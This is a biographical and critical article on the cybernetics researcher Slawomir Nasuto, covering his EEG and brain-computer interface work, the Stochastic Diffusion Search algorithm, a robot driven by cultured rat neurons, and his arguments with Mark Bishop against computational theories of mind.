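# Slawomir Nasuto: Cybernetics Researcher and Critic of Computational Theories of Mind

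## Nasuto's training, posts and brain research at Reading

Slawomir J. Nasuto is a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England. He studies the electrical activity of human brains and of nerve cells grown in dishes, and builds machines that respond to both. Since the late 1990s he has also written about the nature of minds, usually with the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop. They argue against computationalism, the view that thinking is computation, so that a system running the right program would have a mind.

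Cybernetics is the study of how systems, whether animals, machines or a mixture, regulate themselves and one another through feedback. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in the 1940s. William Harwin, one of Nasuto's colleagues at Reading, defines it more briefly on his page, *William Harwin*, as "the study of interacting systems".

Nasuto rejects computationalism, although cybernetics largely involves describing brains and machines in the same mathematics. Mazur (2013), in *Darling, Which of Us Is the Robot?*, interviewed him for the New Zealand news site Scoop, and he told her that his group's inquiry into computing began from the premise that computation "cannot fundamentally describe mind or cognition". His laboratory experience does not settle the matter, because no recording from a brain could show by itself that minds are not computations. It does give him close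 knowledge of both brains and machines, and the chance to build a robot controlled by living rat neurons, a system that philosophers would otherwise have to imagine.

### Education and posts

According to the University of Reading, Nasuto received an MSc in mathematics from Maria Curie-Skłodowska University in Lublin, Poland, in 1993 and a PhD in cybernetics from Reading in 1999. In his doctoral thesis, *Resource allocation analysis of the stochastic diffusion search* (Nasuto, 1999), he worked out the mathematics of Stochastic Diffusion Search (SDS), Bishop's swarm algorithm in which many simple agents partially test guesses and pass on the promising ones. He joined the academic staff of Reading's School of Systems Engineering in 2000 and became Professor of Cybernetics on 1 October 2012, according to the university's *Academic promotions from 1 October 2012* (2012).

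Nasuto directs the Brain Embodiment Laboratory. At the end of 2013 he told Mazur that he had needed two or three years to persuade the university to provide it, and that it was almost ready. The University of Reading's *Slawomir Nasuto*, a profile on the laboratory's site, describes two experimental facilities, one for cultures of neurons and the other for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn recorded brain activity into signals for a machine. His University of Reading staff page, also titled *Slawomir Nasuto*, explains that the group uses both because it wants to follow information processing in the nervous system at several scales, from neurons on a grid of electrodes to recordings of the whole brain, and from one person's intentions to the coordination of people in groups.

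The staff page lists him as Head of Biomedical Engineering, but his research profile and the staff list of the University of Reading's School of Biological Sciences both list him as deputy research leader of the division of Biomedical Sciences and Biomedical Engineering. None of these pages is dated, so it is unclear which administrative title is current.

Bishop's career explains how he and Nasuto came to work together. Bishop recalled on the podcast Pondering AI that he took his PhD in 1989 and then joined the cybernetics faculty at Reading. He also said that John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which he encountered during the doctorate, had turned him from an advocate of AI into a sceptic. He was still at Reading in October 2000, when The Register announced his talk on why computers cannot become conscious. The article, *Colleague kicks Captain Cyborg in the nuts* (2000), made fun of the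 contrast with Kevin Warwick, a professor in the same department who told the press the opposite. *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a paper its journal received in July 2002, still listed his address as Reading. He had moved to Goldsmiths, part of the University of London, by 19 November 2003, the date on *Minimum Stable Convergence Criteria for Stochastic Diffusion Search* (Myatt, Bishop and Nasuto, 2003).

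Bishop became Professor of Cognitive Computing at Goldsmiths and held that title in 2010, according to *Author biographies* in the journal *Kybernetes*. He retired in 2020, according to AbeBooks' *J. Mark Bishop*. His collaboration with Nasuto began when they shared a department and continued for two decades after he moved. Most of the joint philosophical papers in the University of Reading's *Items where Author is "Nasuto, Professor Slawomir"* appeared in that later period.

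### Brain signals, connections and the shapes of neurons

The same list has 180 items, most of them unrelated to Bishop or to philosophy. The largest group concerns electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of a very large number of neurons, blurred by the skull and mixed with much larger signals from blinks and muscles. Researchers have to remove these larger signals before they can read an intention from the recording. Nasuto and Nicolaou published on removing them automatically in 2007, and in 2013 Nasuto published a comparison of methods with Daly, Nicolaou and Warwick.

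Once the signal has been cleaned, it has to be described. The standard approach treats it as a sum of sine waves of fixed frequency, which suits brain rhythms poorly because they drift and fade. Nasuto and Sweeney-Reed instead used empirical mode decomposition. This method finds the signal's local peaks and troughs, draws one smooth curve through the peaks and another through the troughs, and subtracts the average of the two curves from the signal. Repeating these steps leaves a single oscillation, whose rate may vary over time. The method then removes that oscillation and starts again on the remainder. In 2007 they used it to detect synchronisation, the locking together of rhythms at different electrodes, and in 2009 they applied it to movements that people make at their own pace.

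Movement is also the subject of the most distinctive BCI work on the University of Reading's list. BCIs that respond to movement commonly rely on changes in signal power in particular frequency bands over the part of the brain that controls the limbs. In a series of papers from 2014 to 2021, Wairagkar, Hayashi and Nasuto instead studied how far the signal at one moment depends on its own past. The basic quantity is the autocorrelation, which measures how well the signal matches a copy of itself shifted by a delay. If the match weakens slowly as the delay grows, the signal depends on its past for longer. In their 2018 paper in *PLOS ONE*, they treated such temporal dependencies as possible signs that a person intends to move. A 2016 conference paper had already used the measure in a BCI for rehabilitation with virtual reality and soft robots, and the 2021 paper covered imagined as well as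 actual movements.

The rehabilitation work has since reached patients. Krueger and colleagues, a team of twenty that included Nasuto, reported in *Scientific Reports* in 2024 that a BCI improved the recovery of movement after stroke. The approach relies on Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of connections between neurons that are active at the same time. A patient who tries to move a weakened limb produces brain activity even when the limb barely responds. The attempt and the machine's response should reinforce each other only if they coincide, so the team credited the gain to timing. The study was not Nasuto's alone, but it is probably the clearest example of his field helping people.

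In separate research, Nasuto worked with Daly, Miranda and others to link EEG to music. In 2015 they reported in *Brain and Cognition* that brain activity and acoustic features together predict the emotions that music induces. They then worked towards an interface that would detect a listener's emotional state and change the music to suit it. In 2020 they published recordings from listeners as an open dataset.

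Much of this depends on connectivity. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, functional connectivity is statistical dependence between signals from two places, and effective connectivity is the influence that one place has on another. Researchers can observe functional connectivity fairly directly in an EEG record, but they have to infer the other two. In 2022, Abdalbari and colleagues, including Nasuto, used a measure called Granger causality to study influences within the brain, and between brain and heart, during waking and sleep. One signal Granger-causes another if its past values improve the prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Because this tests only prediction, a hidden third source driving both signals can produce a misleading result. A more direct method is to disturb the brain and observe the response. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS)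 excites a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull, and Daly, Williams and Nasuto concluded in 2024 that the spread of the resulting activity reflects effective connectivity. The newest papers on the list are from that year.

Nasuto also did earlier work on neuroanatomy. A neuron receives most of its input through branches called dendrites, and their shape affects how the cell responds. Krichmar, Nasuto and colleagues examined this effect in 2002 by simulating cells from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Such simulations need accurate digital tracings of real neurons, which are slow to make by hand from a stack of microscope images. Neuromantic, a program that Myatt, Hadlington, Ascoli and Nasuto described in 2012, divides the work between the user and the software, with modes ranging from mostly manual to partly automatic.

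Nasuto can simulate neurons on a computer and deny that minds are computations without contradiction, just as meteorologists can simulate storms without thinking that the weather is a program. He made much the same point to Mazur, saying that science and engineering use computers every day to approximate functions that are not themselves symbolic. A successful simulation does not settle what the simulated thing is, so his laboratory results are not evidence for or against computationalism, and a convinced computationalist could have obtained all of them.

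### Computationalism and the Chinese Room

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave computationalism its classic form in the 1960s. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) set out his reasoning in *From Maps to Metabolism*. It starts from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a mechanical procedure, which reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. The same Turing machine can run on very different hardware, just as the same psychological state, such as pain, can occur in animals with very different bodies. Putnam also held that a state counts as pain because of its function, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it combines with other states. He concluded that the best explanation of the parallel is that psychological states are the states of a Turing machine. Because this is an inference to the best explanation, a critic can accept all three observations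 and still look for a better one.

In Bishop and Nasuto's formal version of computationalism, knowing or believing something is a computational relation to an inner representation that has content, and a change of mind is a computational operation on such representations. Computational functionalism is the form of computationalism which holds that the right computation is also enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of, so silicon would work as well as cells. The theory appeals strongly to scientists because it turns the question of how to build a mind into the question of which program to write.

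Speaking to Mazur without Bishop, Nasuto made a narrower objection, to the belief that the brain manipulates symbolic representations of reality as a Turing machine does. He said that operating systems and the internet consist of algorithms but interact continually with the outside world, which in his view takes them beyond what a classical Turing machine can compute. He compared them to a chain, which bends although every link is rigid. The comparison is open to dispute, because a program that receives input as it runs still works out each output from the input so far, and a computationalist would count the whole system as computation.

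The best-known attack on computationalism is the Chinese Room argument, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980 in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He uses the rulebook to work out, from the shapes alone, which characters to copy out and pass back. He doesn't know that the slips are questions, and his replies are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, even though he understands none of the Chinese.

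Searle then applies this to computers. The rulebook is a program, and the man following it does everything a computer does when it runs one. If following the program does not give him an understanding of Chinese, then running it cannot be what gives a computer understanding. His general principle is that programs work on the form of symbols (syntax), understanding concerns what symbols mean (semantics), and syntax is never enough for semantics. The argument assumes that the machine's answers are perfect and concerns only whether it understands.

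Defenders of computationalism have often answered with the systems reply. They say the man does not understand Chinese because he is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and slips of paper. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still does not know what a single character means. Many defenders still hold that the memorised program could sustain a second understander in the same head, whose Chinese the English speaker cannot access. Searle thought this absurd. They disagree about whether the man's sincere report that he understands no Chinese covers everything going on inside him. The thought experiment cannot settle this, because it relies on that report from the start.

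Supporters of the robot reply concede more to Searle. They accept that the room as he described it lacks understanding, but attribute this to its isolation from the world. If the program were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, and could move about and act on things, they argue, its symbols would acquire meaning from their causal links with the world. Searle made two objections, both of which Bishop and Nasuto endorse. First, the reply concedes that thinking is more than the manipulation of formal symbols, which is what he had set out to show. Second, the camera and limbs change nothing for the man, who can sit inside the robot and follow his rules as before. He receives further symbols from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out drive motors without his knowing it.

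The first point is the stronger of the two. Someone who says that a program needs the right connections to the world has given up the claim that the program alone is enough. But they may be content with the weaker claim that computation and connections together make a mind. Searle's only argument against that claim is the second point, which again treats the man's ignorance as proof that nothing else in the robot understands.

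Searle considered brains to be machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial machine might think too if it had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". He never described those powers in much detail, and Nasuto and Bishop have tried to identify them in much of their joint writing.

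## The first work with Mark Bishop: a search algorithm and communicating neurons

Nasuto's collaboration with Bishop began with the mathematics of Stochastic Diffusion Search (SDS), an algorithm Bishop had introduced in 1989, drawing on Geoffrey Hinton's work on recognising three-dimensional objects. In his doctorate, Nasuto was the first to study the algorithm's behaviour systematically. By the end of it, he and Bishop were arguing that neurons might work in a similar way.

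### How the search works

SDS looks for a known pattern in a larger body of data, such as a word in a text or a face in an image, and finds the closest match if the exact pattern is absent. It uses many simple agents, each of which holds a guess about the pattern's position. In the test phase of each round, every agent picks one part of the pattern at random and checks whether that part is present at its guessed position. Agents that find the part become active, and the others become inactive. In the diffusion phase, each inactive agent picks another agent at random and copies its guess if that agent is active. Otherwise, the inactive agent makes a new guess. Active agents keep their guesses and test another random part in the next round.

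al-Rifaie and Bishop (2013), in *Stochastic Diffusion Search Review*, follow four agents as they look for the letters SIB in a string of sixteen letters. All four fail their first test and guess again. In the second round one of them lands on the right position, checks the middle letter and passes. A second agent copies it, then the other two do, and in the fourth round all four are active at the right place.

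No agent compares the whole pattern, so each test takes little computation but is unreliable. A wrong position that shares a letter with the pattern will sometimes pass. But the agent there has to test a different letter later, so agents keep leaving poor matches but stay at good ones. In a 2015 version of their mathematical analysis, Nasuto and Bishop compared the copying to the behaviour of the ant *Leptothorax acervorum*, in which a forager that has found food leads a single nestmate to it.

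Engineers have used SDS to track lips in video, work out the position of a robotic wheelchair and choose sites for radio transmitters. In 2008, Nasuto and Hernandez-Carrascal used it to track features from which meteorologists estimate winds.

### Convergence, speed and the allocation of agents

A small made-up case illustrates why copying matters. Suppose that there are 100 positions, that one matches the pattern perfectly, and that the others do not match it in any part. Let x be the share of agents on the match. These agents always pass and stay where they are. Each of the others picks an agent at random, and with probability x that agent is on the match. Otherwise it guesses afresh and has one chance in a hundred of being right. The expected share in the next round is therefore roughly

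x + (1 − x)(x + (1 − x)/100).

The share starts at 0.01 and rises to 0.03, 0.07, 0.14, 0.27, 0.47, 0.72 and then 0.92, passing 0.9 after seven rounds. Without copying, the same agents would reach only about 0.08 in seven rounds and would need about 230 to pass 0.9. With a small population, the early rounds depend heavily on luck, and the real figures would vary around these.

Nasuto's analyses cover the general case, in which the best match may be imperfect. Nasuto and Bishop (1999) proved in *Convergence analysis of stochastic diffusion search* that SDS settles into a statistical equilibrium once it has located the best match. Agents may still join and leave the cluster at that match, but its size fluctuates around a stable average. If the data contains a perfect match and nothing else similar, all the agents end up on that match.

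In *Time complexity analysis of the Stochastic Diffusion Search*, Nasuto, Bishop and Lauria (1998) proved that for some settings the search time is sub-linear, meaning it grows more slowly than the amount of data. According to al-Rifaie and Bishop, this holds above a certain critical size, and below it the time is roughly constant. They measure convergence time in rounds, and every agent acts in every round. An ordinary processor that simulates the agents one after another therefore needs many steps for each round.

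Most of the thesis concerns how many agents settle on the best match. Nasuto adapted a model that the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised in 1907, in which balls move at random between two urns until each holds about half of them. In his version the balls are agents, and the urns are the active and inactive states. Agents influence one another, so the chance of moving between urns changes as the search goes on. Nasuto and Bishop proved in *Steady State Resource Allocation Analysis of the Stochastic Diffusion Search* that these chances approach fixed values. In the long run the agents therefore behave like independent balls, and the number of active ones follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses.

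They checked the model by having 1,000 agents search for a string of characters. A random guess had one chance in a thousand of hitting the best match. They varied the probability that an agent on the best match would fail its test, which in a string search is the share of characters that differ from the pattern.

| Chance of failing a test at the best match | Active agents predicted | Active agents in simulation |
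|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 888 | 889 |
| 0.2 | 750 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The sharp fall near 0.5 follows from the copying rule. While a cluster is small, about one inactive agent copies each active one per round, which doubles the cluster. If half the agents then fail their tests, the cluster returns to its previous size, and at higher failure rates copying cannot sustain it. The same mechanism makes SDS good at distinguishing a close match from a slightly worse one, because small differences in quality produce large differences in cluster size.

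However, Nasuto found that SDS favours exploiting a good position over exploring for a better one, and he derived two variants, context-free and context-sensitive SDS, that balance the two differently. Myatt and colleagues, including Bishop and Nasuto, later calculated how good a match has to be for a stable cluster to form in noisy data, which lets an engineer judge in advance whether SDS suits a problem.

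### The case against neurons as calculators

In the 1999 paper *Communication as an emergent metaphor for neuronal operation*, Nasuto, Bishop and Kerstin Dautenhahn, a colleague in the cybernetics department at Reading, objected to the standard model of the neuron, which goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. In this model, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed rule to the total. Its output is a single number representing its average firing rate, and a network of such neurons learns by adjusting the weights.

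Part of their case was biological. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Some areas of the cortex respond so quickly, and with so few spikes, that a receiving neuron would have no time to estimate an average firing rate. The intervals between spikes can also carry much more information than the average rate, since many arrangements of spikes share the same rate. There was also evidence that a neuron can select among its inputs by when they arrive and where on its dendrites they land.

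They also complained that sums and averages often make no sense for what the numbers represent. They saw standard networks as non-linear statistical regression, and found it hard to imagine how such a network could develop symbolic representation and logical inference. This part of their case is much weaker now, because networks built from weighted sums have since learned to write programs and follow long arguments. The biological evidence still stands, but it counts against one simple model rather than against computation. A neuron that filters its inputs by time and place could be computing a more complicated function, so a defender of computationalism could accept all of these findings.

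Nasuto and colleagues also made a conceptual objection. They held that computation is "an intentional notion", meaning that a physical process counts as computation only for someone able to interpret it. They gave the example of a spring, which by Hooke's law stretches in proportion to a moderate force applied to it. A person who knows the law could use the spring to multiply and read off the answer as a length, but the spring itself only stretches. In their view, saying that neurons compute is like saying that the spring computes how far to stretch. If the brain's activity needs an interpreter before it can count as computation, the theory has to put one inside the head and then explain that interpreter's mind. Nasuto and Bishop later developed this into a full argument that computation is relative to an observer.

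The three proposed that neurons communicate rather than calculate. On this account, a neuron selects some of the signals it receives and passes on parts of them, depending on its own history and on what other neurons are doing. This would explain why neurons fire erratically in a living brain but reliably in isolation, because a signal that matters to one neuron is noise to another. They anticipated the objection that simple model neurons can already do many of the brain's tasks, and replied that what artificial neurons can compute is a mathematical question, whereas how the brain performs those tasks is an empirical one.

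### NESTOR and the 2009 network

To make the proposal concrete, they described a network called NESTOR (NEural STochastic diffusion search netwORk), in which model neurons carry out SDS. It has an artificial retina, a set of memory neurons that hold the target, and a layer of matching neurons connected to both and to one another. The spike train from each receptor in the retina consists of a tag, which gives the receptor's position, and the feature the receptor has detected.

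The matching neurons act as the agents of SDS. Each one tests a guess, carried by a tag, by comparing the feature it receives from the retina with the corresponding feature from memory. If the features agree, the neuron diffuses the guess by sending the tag on, unchanged, to other neurons. The neurons rely on delays and on detecting signals that coincide, and do no arithmetic on what they receive. A tag that has passed also affects which signals a neuron accepts next. When the search succeeds, a large group of matching neurons fires in synchrony.

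*Neural Stochastic Diffusion Search Network* (Nasuto and Bishop, 1998) had already proposed such a network as a theoretical solution to the binding problem, which is to explain how the brain combines an object's colour, shape and movement into one object when it processes them in different places. A popular theory was that neurons bind features together by firing in synchrony. In NESTOR, tags bind the features by recording where each one belongs, and synchrony may simply be a result. *Attention through self-synchronisation in the spiking neuron stochastic diffusion network* (De Meyer and Nasuto, 2000) extended this to attention. It described a network that coded information in the intervals between spikes. Each neuron fired on its own schedule until the network attended to a pattern, and then many neurons synchronised. When there were several patterns, switching attention changed which activity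 was synchronous.

*Communicating neurons* (Nasuto, Bishop and De Meyer, 2009) presented the fullest version of the network, a decade after the first proposal. The network finds the best fit to a stored memory within a stimulus, so it can retrieve memories from partial matches. It does this in linear time, which is slower than the sub-linear time proved for SDS under some settings. Because each signal carries a tag, the neurons handle "tokens" rather than "types", for example the redness of a particular spot instead of redness in general.

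This work shows that a network can search, attend and bind features by passing messages with spikes, but not that brains do it this way. One difficulty is that standard SDS allows any agent to contact any other, whereas a real neuron reaches only a small fraction of the brain. De Meyer, Bishop and Nasuto (2002) eased this difficulty somewhat in *Small-World Effects in Lattice Stochastic Diffusion Search*. They restricted the connections between agents, mainly to make the algorithm easier to build in hardware, and found that the algorithm kept its general properties.

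### Is communication any better off?

The argument about interpreters can also be made against communication. A voltage that travels from one neuron to another is a physical event, like the stretching of a spring, and it seems to become a message only if it means something to a receiver. In 1999, Nasuto and colleagues argued that communication is more than a human projection, since even simple organisms must communicate to survive. This is plausible for whole organisms, because an animal that misreads an alarm call may die whether or not a scientist is watching. It is harder to defend for neurons, and the three researchers did not claim that a single neuron could access the meaning of a signal. If the meaning exists only for the whole animal, a computationalist can similarly reply that the animal uses what its neurons compute, so no further interpreter is needed.

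SDS is also an algorithm, and its test is a simple comparison with a yes-or-no answer. Searle's man in the Chinese Room could run the entire search with a list of guesses and some dice. Anyone who accepts the Chinese Room argument, as Nasuto and Bishop do, has to conclude that running SDS is not enough for understanding.

In *Stochastic Diffusion Search applied to Trees* (2013), Tanay, Bishop, Nasuto and colleagues dismissed as irrelevant the fact that their version of SDS ran on a digital computer. They argued that what matters is the level at which the system solves the problem, where many agents interact without central control. This is a real difference, but it is between two kinds of computation, parallel and sequential. They accepted that computational descriptions of cognition are viable, and denied only that cognition is merely computational.

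The answer from 1999 is more modest and more convincing. Nasuto and colleagues called communication "also metaphorical" and expected the most realistic model neurons to combine their model with McCulloch and Pitts's, so they do not have to show that neurons literally exchange messages. But the choice between the two metaphors then depends on which helps scientists build better models of the brain. Computationalists mean their claim literally, so a more helpful metaphor cannot refute it. The argument about interpreters might refute it, but that argument does not rely on SDS or NESTOR.

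### The Templeton project

Nasuto and Bishop returned to the idea in a two-year project funded by the John Templeton Foundation, a US philanthropic organisation. The University of Reading's *Cognition as Communication and Interaction* page lists Matthew Spencer and Etienne Roesch, both at Reading, as the other members of the group. The foundation's website description of the project opens with the question "What might cognition be if not computation?"

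The group planned to spend the first year showing that meaning can arise in systems of communicating agents and finding out what such systems can compute. It planned to draw on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continuously produces its own components, and enactivism, the view that cognition arises from a living body acting in its world. In the second year, it planned to replace the separate agents with coupled oscillators that vary continuously. The group hoped the work would lead to a new paradigm in cognitive science and neuroscience.

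One product was the 2013 paper in which Tanay and colleagues thanked the foundation for its support. It extended SDS to planning ahead in games such as chess. Programs often judge a move by playing many random games from it, but this can mislead if the opponent has one strong reply among several weak ones. In the paper's method, every position in the tree of possible moves can have its own population of agents, each backing one move. A chain of agents from successive positions forms a line of play, and random moves complete the game. The winner's agents in the chain then become active and the loser's become inactive. Agents then copy one another within their own population, and some move to more promising parts of the tree.

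The group tried this on a small tree designed as a trap. Under random play, the right-hand move gave the first player a 75% chance of winning and the left-hand move 50%, but against a perfect opponent the left-hand move wins and the right-hand move loses. The agents gathered on the right at first, but a population of 100 had settled on the left by the twelfth round. With enough agents, the method finds the best move against a perfect opponent.

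An accompanying paper proposed a broader notion of computation that covers both step-by-step programs and decentralised systems of this kind. Both papers concern what communicating agents can compute. The project's more ambitious aim was to show how meaning arises among such agents. The game-playing agents do not advance this aim because they only register wins and losses under rules a programmer supplied.

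## The robot with rat neurons and the zombie mouse argument

While developing the theory of communicating neurons, Nasuto worked with Kevin Warwick, the pharmacologist Ben Whalley and others at Reading to build an animat, a small wheeled robot controlled by living rat neurons grown in a dish. In the robot reply to Searle's Chinese Room argument, opponents had imagined a program controlling a mechanical body. The animat used nervous tissue instead of a program. Nasuto and Bishop argued that the Chinese Room argument still applied to it, though it seemed a good candidate for an exception. They then invented the zombie mouse to show that even a complete living body is not enough to escape the argument if formal rules drive it.

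### How the animat worked

In *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain* (2010), Warwick, Xydas and colleagues started with cortical tissue from rat embryos. They separated the cells with enzymes, which destroyed the existing connections, and placed them in a dish with an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes in its base. The electrodes could record spikes from nearby cells and stimulate them. Within an hour the cells were growing towards their neighbours, and within a day they had formed a dense mat of fibres. The first spikes came after about a week, followed by bursts across the whole network. A culture matured at about a month and usually stayed active until three months. The team estimated that each culture held about 100,000 neurons, although Nasuto's later papers say tens of thousands.

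Because the cells rewired themselves at random, nobody could predict which electrodes would be useful. The team stimulated the candidates one at a time, 16 times each, and looked for a suitable pair of input and output electrodes. Neurons near the output electrode had to fire within 100 milliseconds of a pulse at the input electrode more than 60% of the time, and no more than 20% of the time after a pulse anywhere else.

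The robot drove forward in a pen until its sonar detected a wall about 30 centimetres away. A computer then sent a pulse to the input electrode. If the output electrode registered a spike, the computer told the robot to turn. SpaceRef's *Robot with a Biological Brain*, a reposted announcement of the project, says that the robot's "sole means of control is from its own brain". That overstates the neurons' role, because they affected only the timing of the robot's turns. The researchers had decided that a spike at that electrode would trigger a turn.

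Any spike there turned the robot, whether or not it was near a wall. The team therefore counted a turn as meaningful only if a wall had triggered a pulse and the spike followed within 100 milliseconds. For comparison, they replaced the culture with a simple electronic circuit that responds to every pulse. Over more than 100 trials, 46% of turns were meaningful with the live culture (standard deviation 15 percentage points) and 95% with the circuit. In one typical run, the culture responded to 67% of the pulses and produced 22 meaningful turns and 16 spontaneous ones in 140 seconds.

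About half of the robot's turns had nothing to do with walls, and a trivial circuit did better. Warwick and colleagues had expected many spontaneous turns from a culture they had not yet studied closely, and compared its background activity to epilepsy. They also suggested that some turns might be responses to "some thought in the culture", but had no evidence for this. The robot seemed to get better at avoiding walls over time, but they had not yet measured the improvement or reproduced it reliably. The experiment shows that neurons in a dish can form part of a working control loop, but not that they learned to avoid walls.

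A follow-up experiment did not use the turn command. Sonar readings set the rate of stimulation at two input electrodes, between 0.2 and 0.4 pulses a second, and the firing rates at two output electrodes set the speeds of the two wheels. The robot resembles the simple vehicles that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined. Their sensors drive their wheels directly, and they can look purposeful to an observer.

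Cultured neurons have since done considerably better. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had 26 cultures of human neurons steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. They tried about 1,300 stimulation settings over 4,000 hours, and 12 consistently produced learning. With the best settings, the cultures scored 1.18 and 1.25 times as much as a standard learning program in two versions of the task, though only when the cultures and the program had the same small number of moves to learn from. Dishes without neurons showed almost no such learning, so the cells were responsible for it. Nield's *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (2026) reports that neurons have also guided a robot dog to a target for Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind much of this work. In UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to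 solve a goal-directed task* (2026), consistent training raised the success of organoids, small clumps of brain tissue, at balancing a pole from 4.5% to 46%. A demonstration in which Cortical Labs' neurons played the video game Doom is harder to interpret. Buntz's *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (2026) reports the software developer's warning that his decoder might be learning to play without them. The technology remains "years or decades away" from challenging ordinary chips, according to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026).

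### Why sensors are not enough

Nasuto and Bishop took up the philosophical question in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, a paper they gave at a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki and published in 2013. They first considered ordinary robots and sided with Searle against the robot reply. If a computer with sensors had mental states, they argued, so would any modern car. Adding touch, or a sense of where the robot's limbs are, would make the rulebook longer, but they said it would still be a rulebook.

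Many roboticists rely on a subtler idea, the sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, which holds that perceiving an object involves knowing how one's sensations would change if one moved. Nasuto and Bishop questioned what movement adds. In the brain, a link between a movement and a sensation is a pattern of neurons firing together, just like a link between sight and touch. They argued that movement adds nothing new in kind if it contributes only correlations, and that anything more must come from the biology of the body. They overlooked the possibility that movement helps an agent discover what its actions cause, whereas a passive observer sees only what occurs together. A robot can act in this way without biology.

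Nasuto and Bishop concluded that robotics offers only weak embodiment, in which the body is a set of sensors and motors connecting a controller to the world. Strong embodiment, in their sense, requires a living body that maintains itself and has needs. Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno had resisted this requirement in 2006, partly because it would rule out cognition in any artefact that does not construct itself. Nasuto and Bishop replied, fairly, that a requirement can be awkward for robotics and still be true, but this does not show that it is true.

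### "Are you hungry?"

Their main example is the question "Are you hungry?", passed into the Chinese Room in Chinese. Nasuto and Bishop thought the rulebook could handle questions about the outside world, because it can record which symbols go together. But they held that it contains nothing about the state of Searle's body, so he could not use it to answer this question. They imagined cruel interrogators who lock the door and wait. Although Searle could discuss their hunger in Chinese, he would die because he could not ask for food.

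This is wrong as a claim about behaviour. Searle stipulated that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and a native speaker can say whether she is hungry, so the rulebook he described must handle that question too. Nasuto and Bishop acknowledged in a footnote that Searle's original case involved only questions about a story, and they offered their own questions as illustrations of a deeper limitation. But the language models of 2026 produce fluent answers to such questions. The answer may be that they are programs and do not eat, or that their stomach is empty if a user asks them to play a character.

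One could even make the room's answer true. Suppose a sensor measured Searle's blood sugar and passed him the result as another Chinese character. By following the rulebook, he could then send out a request for food whenever the level was low.

This does not refute the claim about understanding, since Searle would get his dinner without knowing that he had asked for it. Nasuto and Bishop stress that real agents have drives, from the chemistry of their cells up to the survival of the whole animal, and that these drives make them act and give information its value. A program has no such drives, and its purposes are those of its designer. This is a serious position, but a machine's success or failure at answering questions cannot support it. It needs a separate argument that symbols get their meaning from bodily needs, and the hunger question does not provide one.

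### From the dish to the mouse

The animat is a harder case because its cells are alive and have metabolic needs. Like intact brains, its cultures developed small-world networks, in which most connections are local but a few steps link any two points. They also had working synapses for acetylcholine, a chemical involved in attention and memory. Steve Potter's group at Georgia Tech had trained an animat to move in a chosen direction by adjusting the stimulation according to what it did. Nasuto and Bishop allowed that such training might one day produce an animat that responds correctly to Chinese characters.

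They still denied that it would understand them, in part because a dish is not a body. They followed Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson, who had examined the thought experiment of a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat while a computer supplies its inputs. Cosmelli and Thompson concluded that the vat would have to be a substitute body that regulates its own internal processes and interacts with the world under the brain's control. The animat's dish falls far short. An incubator keeps it warm, technicians feed it, and the cells fare no better or worse when the robot hits a wall.

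Nasuto and Bishop also objected that the experimenters impose the training from outside, for reasons unconnected with the cells' biology. To show that this is a separate problem, they needed an animal with an intact body. John Chapin's group had already steered rats by remote control, stimulating brain areas that receive signals from the whiskers and rewarding correct turns with a pulse to a pleasure pathway. After several days the rats turned on command without the reward, although they would not do anything they perceived as dangerous. But these rats had wanted the reward and could tell the signals apart, so the commands might have meant something to the rats themselves.

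Optogenetics avoids this complication. Researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons produce light-sensitive proteins, and can then switch those neurons on or off with a laser. When Karl Deisseroth's group shone light into the right motor cortex of a freely moving mouse, the mouse kept turning left until the light went off, then immediately went back to exploring. Making it turn required neither rewards nor its cooperation.

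The zombie mouse is an imagined extension of this experiment. Equipment monitors the mouse's brain and controls the light with millisecond precision. When Chinese characters appear, the equipment drives the brain through a series of states that ends in lever presses spelling out a perfect answer. Nasuto and Bishop expected the mouse to understand none of this, despite its healthy body. Normally an animal's needs lead to its movements, but here the imposed movements come first and create needs, such as a need for energy. They concluded that if the zombie mouse does not understand Chinese, an animat trained in the same way will not either.

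### What the 2015 paper adds

Nasuto, Bishop, Etienne Roesch and Matthew Spencer developed the argument in *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room* (2015). They compared the steered animal to a person with alien hand syndrome, whose hand acts in ways the person does not intend and may try to stop. Such patients can see what the hand is doing, as a bystander could, but they learn nothing about why.

The comparison conveys what it might be like to be the mouse, but it also raises two problems for the argument. The commands to an alien hand come from the patient's own nervous system, so an action can feel foreign without any outside controller. The patient also understands what the hand is doing, such as undoing a button, even though the action doesn't feel like their own, whereas the argument about Chinese depends on a lack of understanding.

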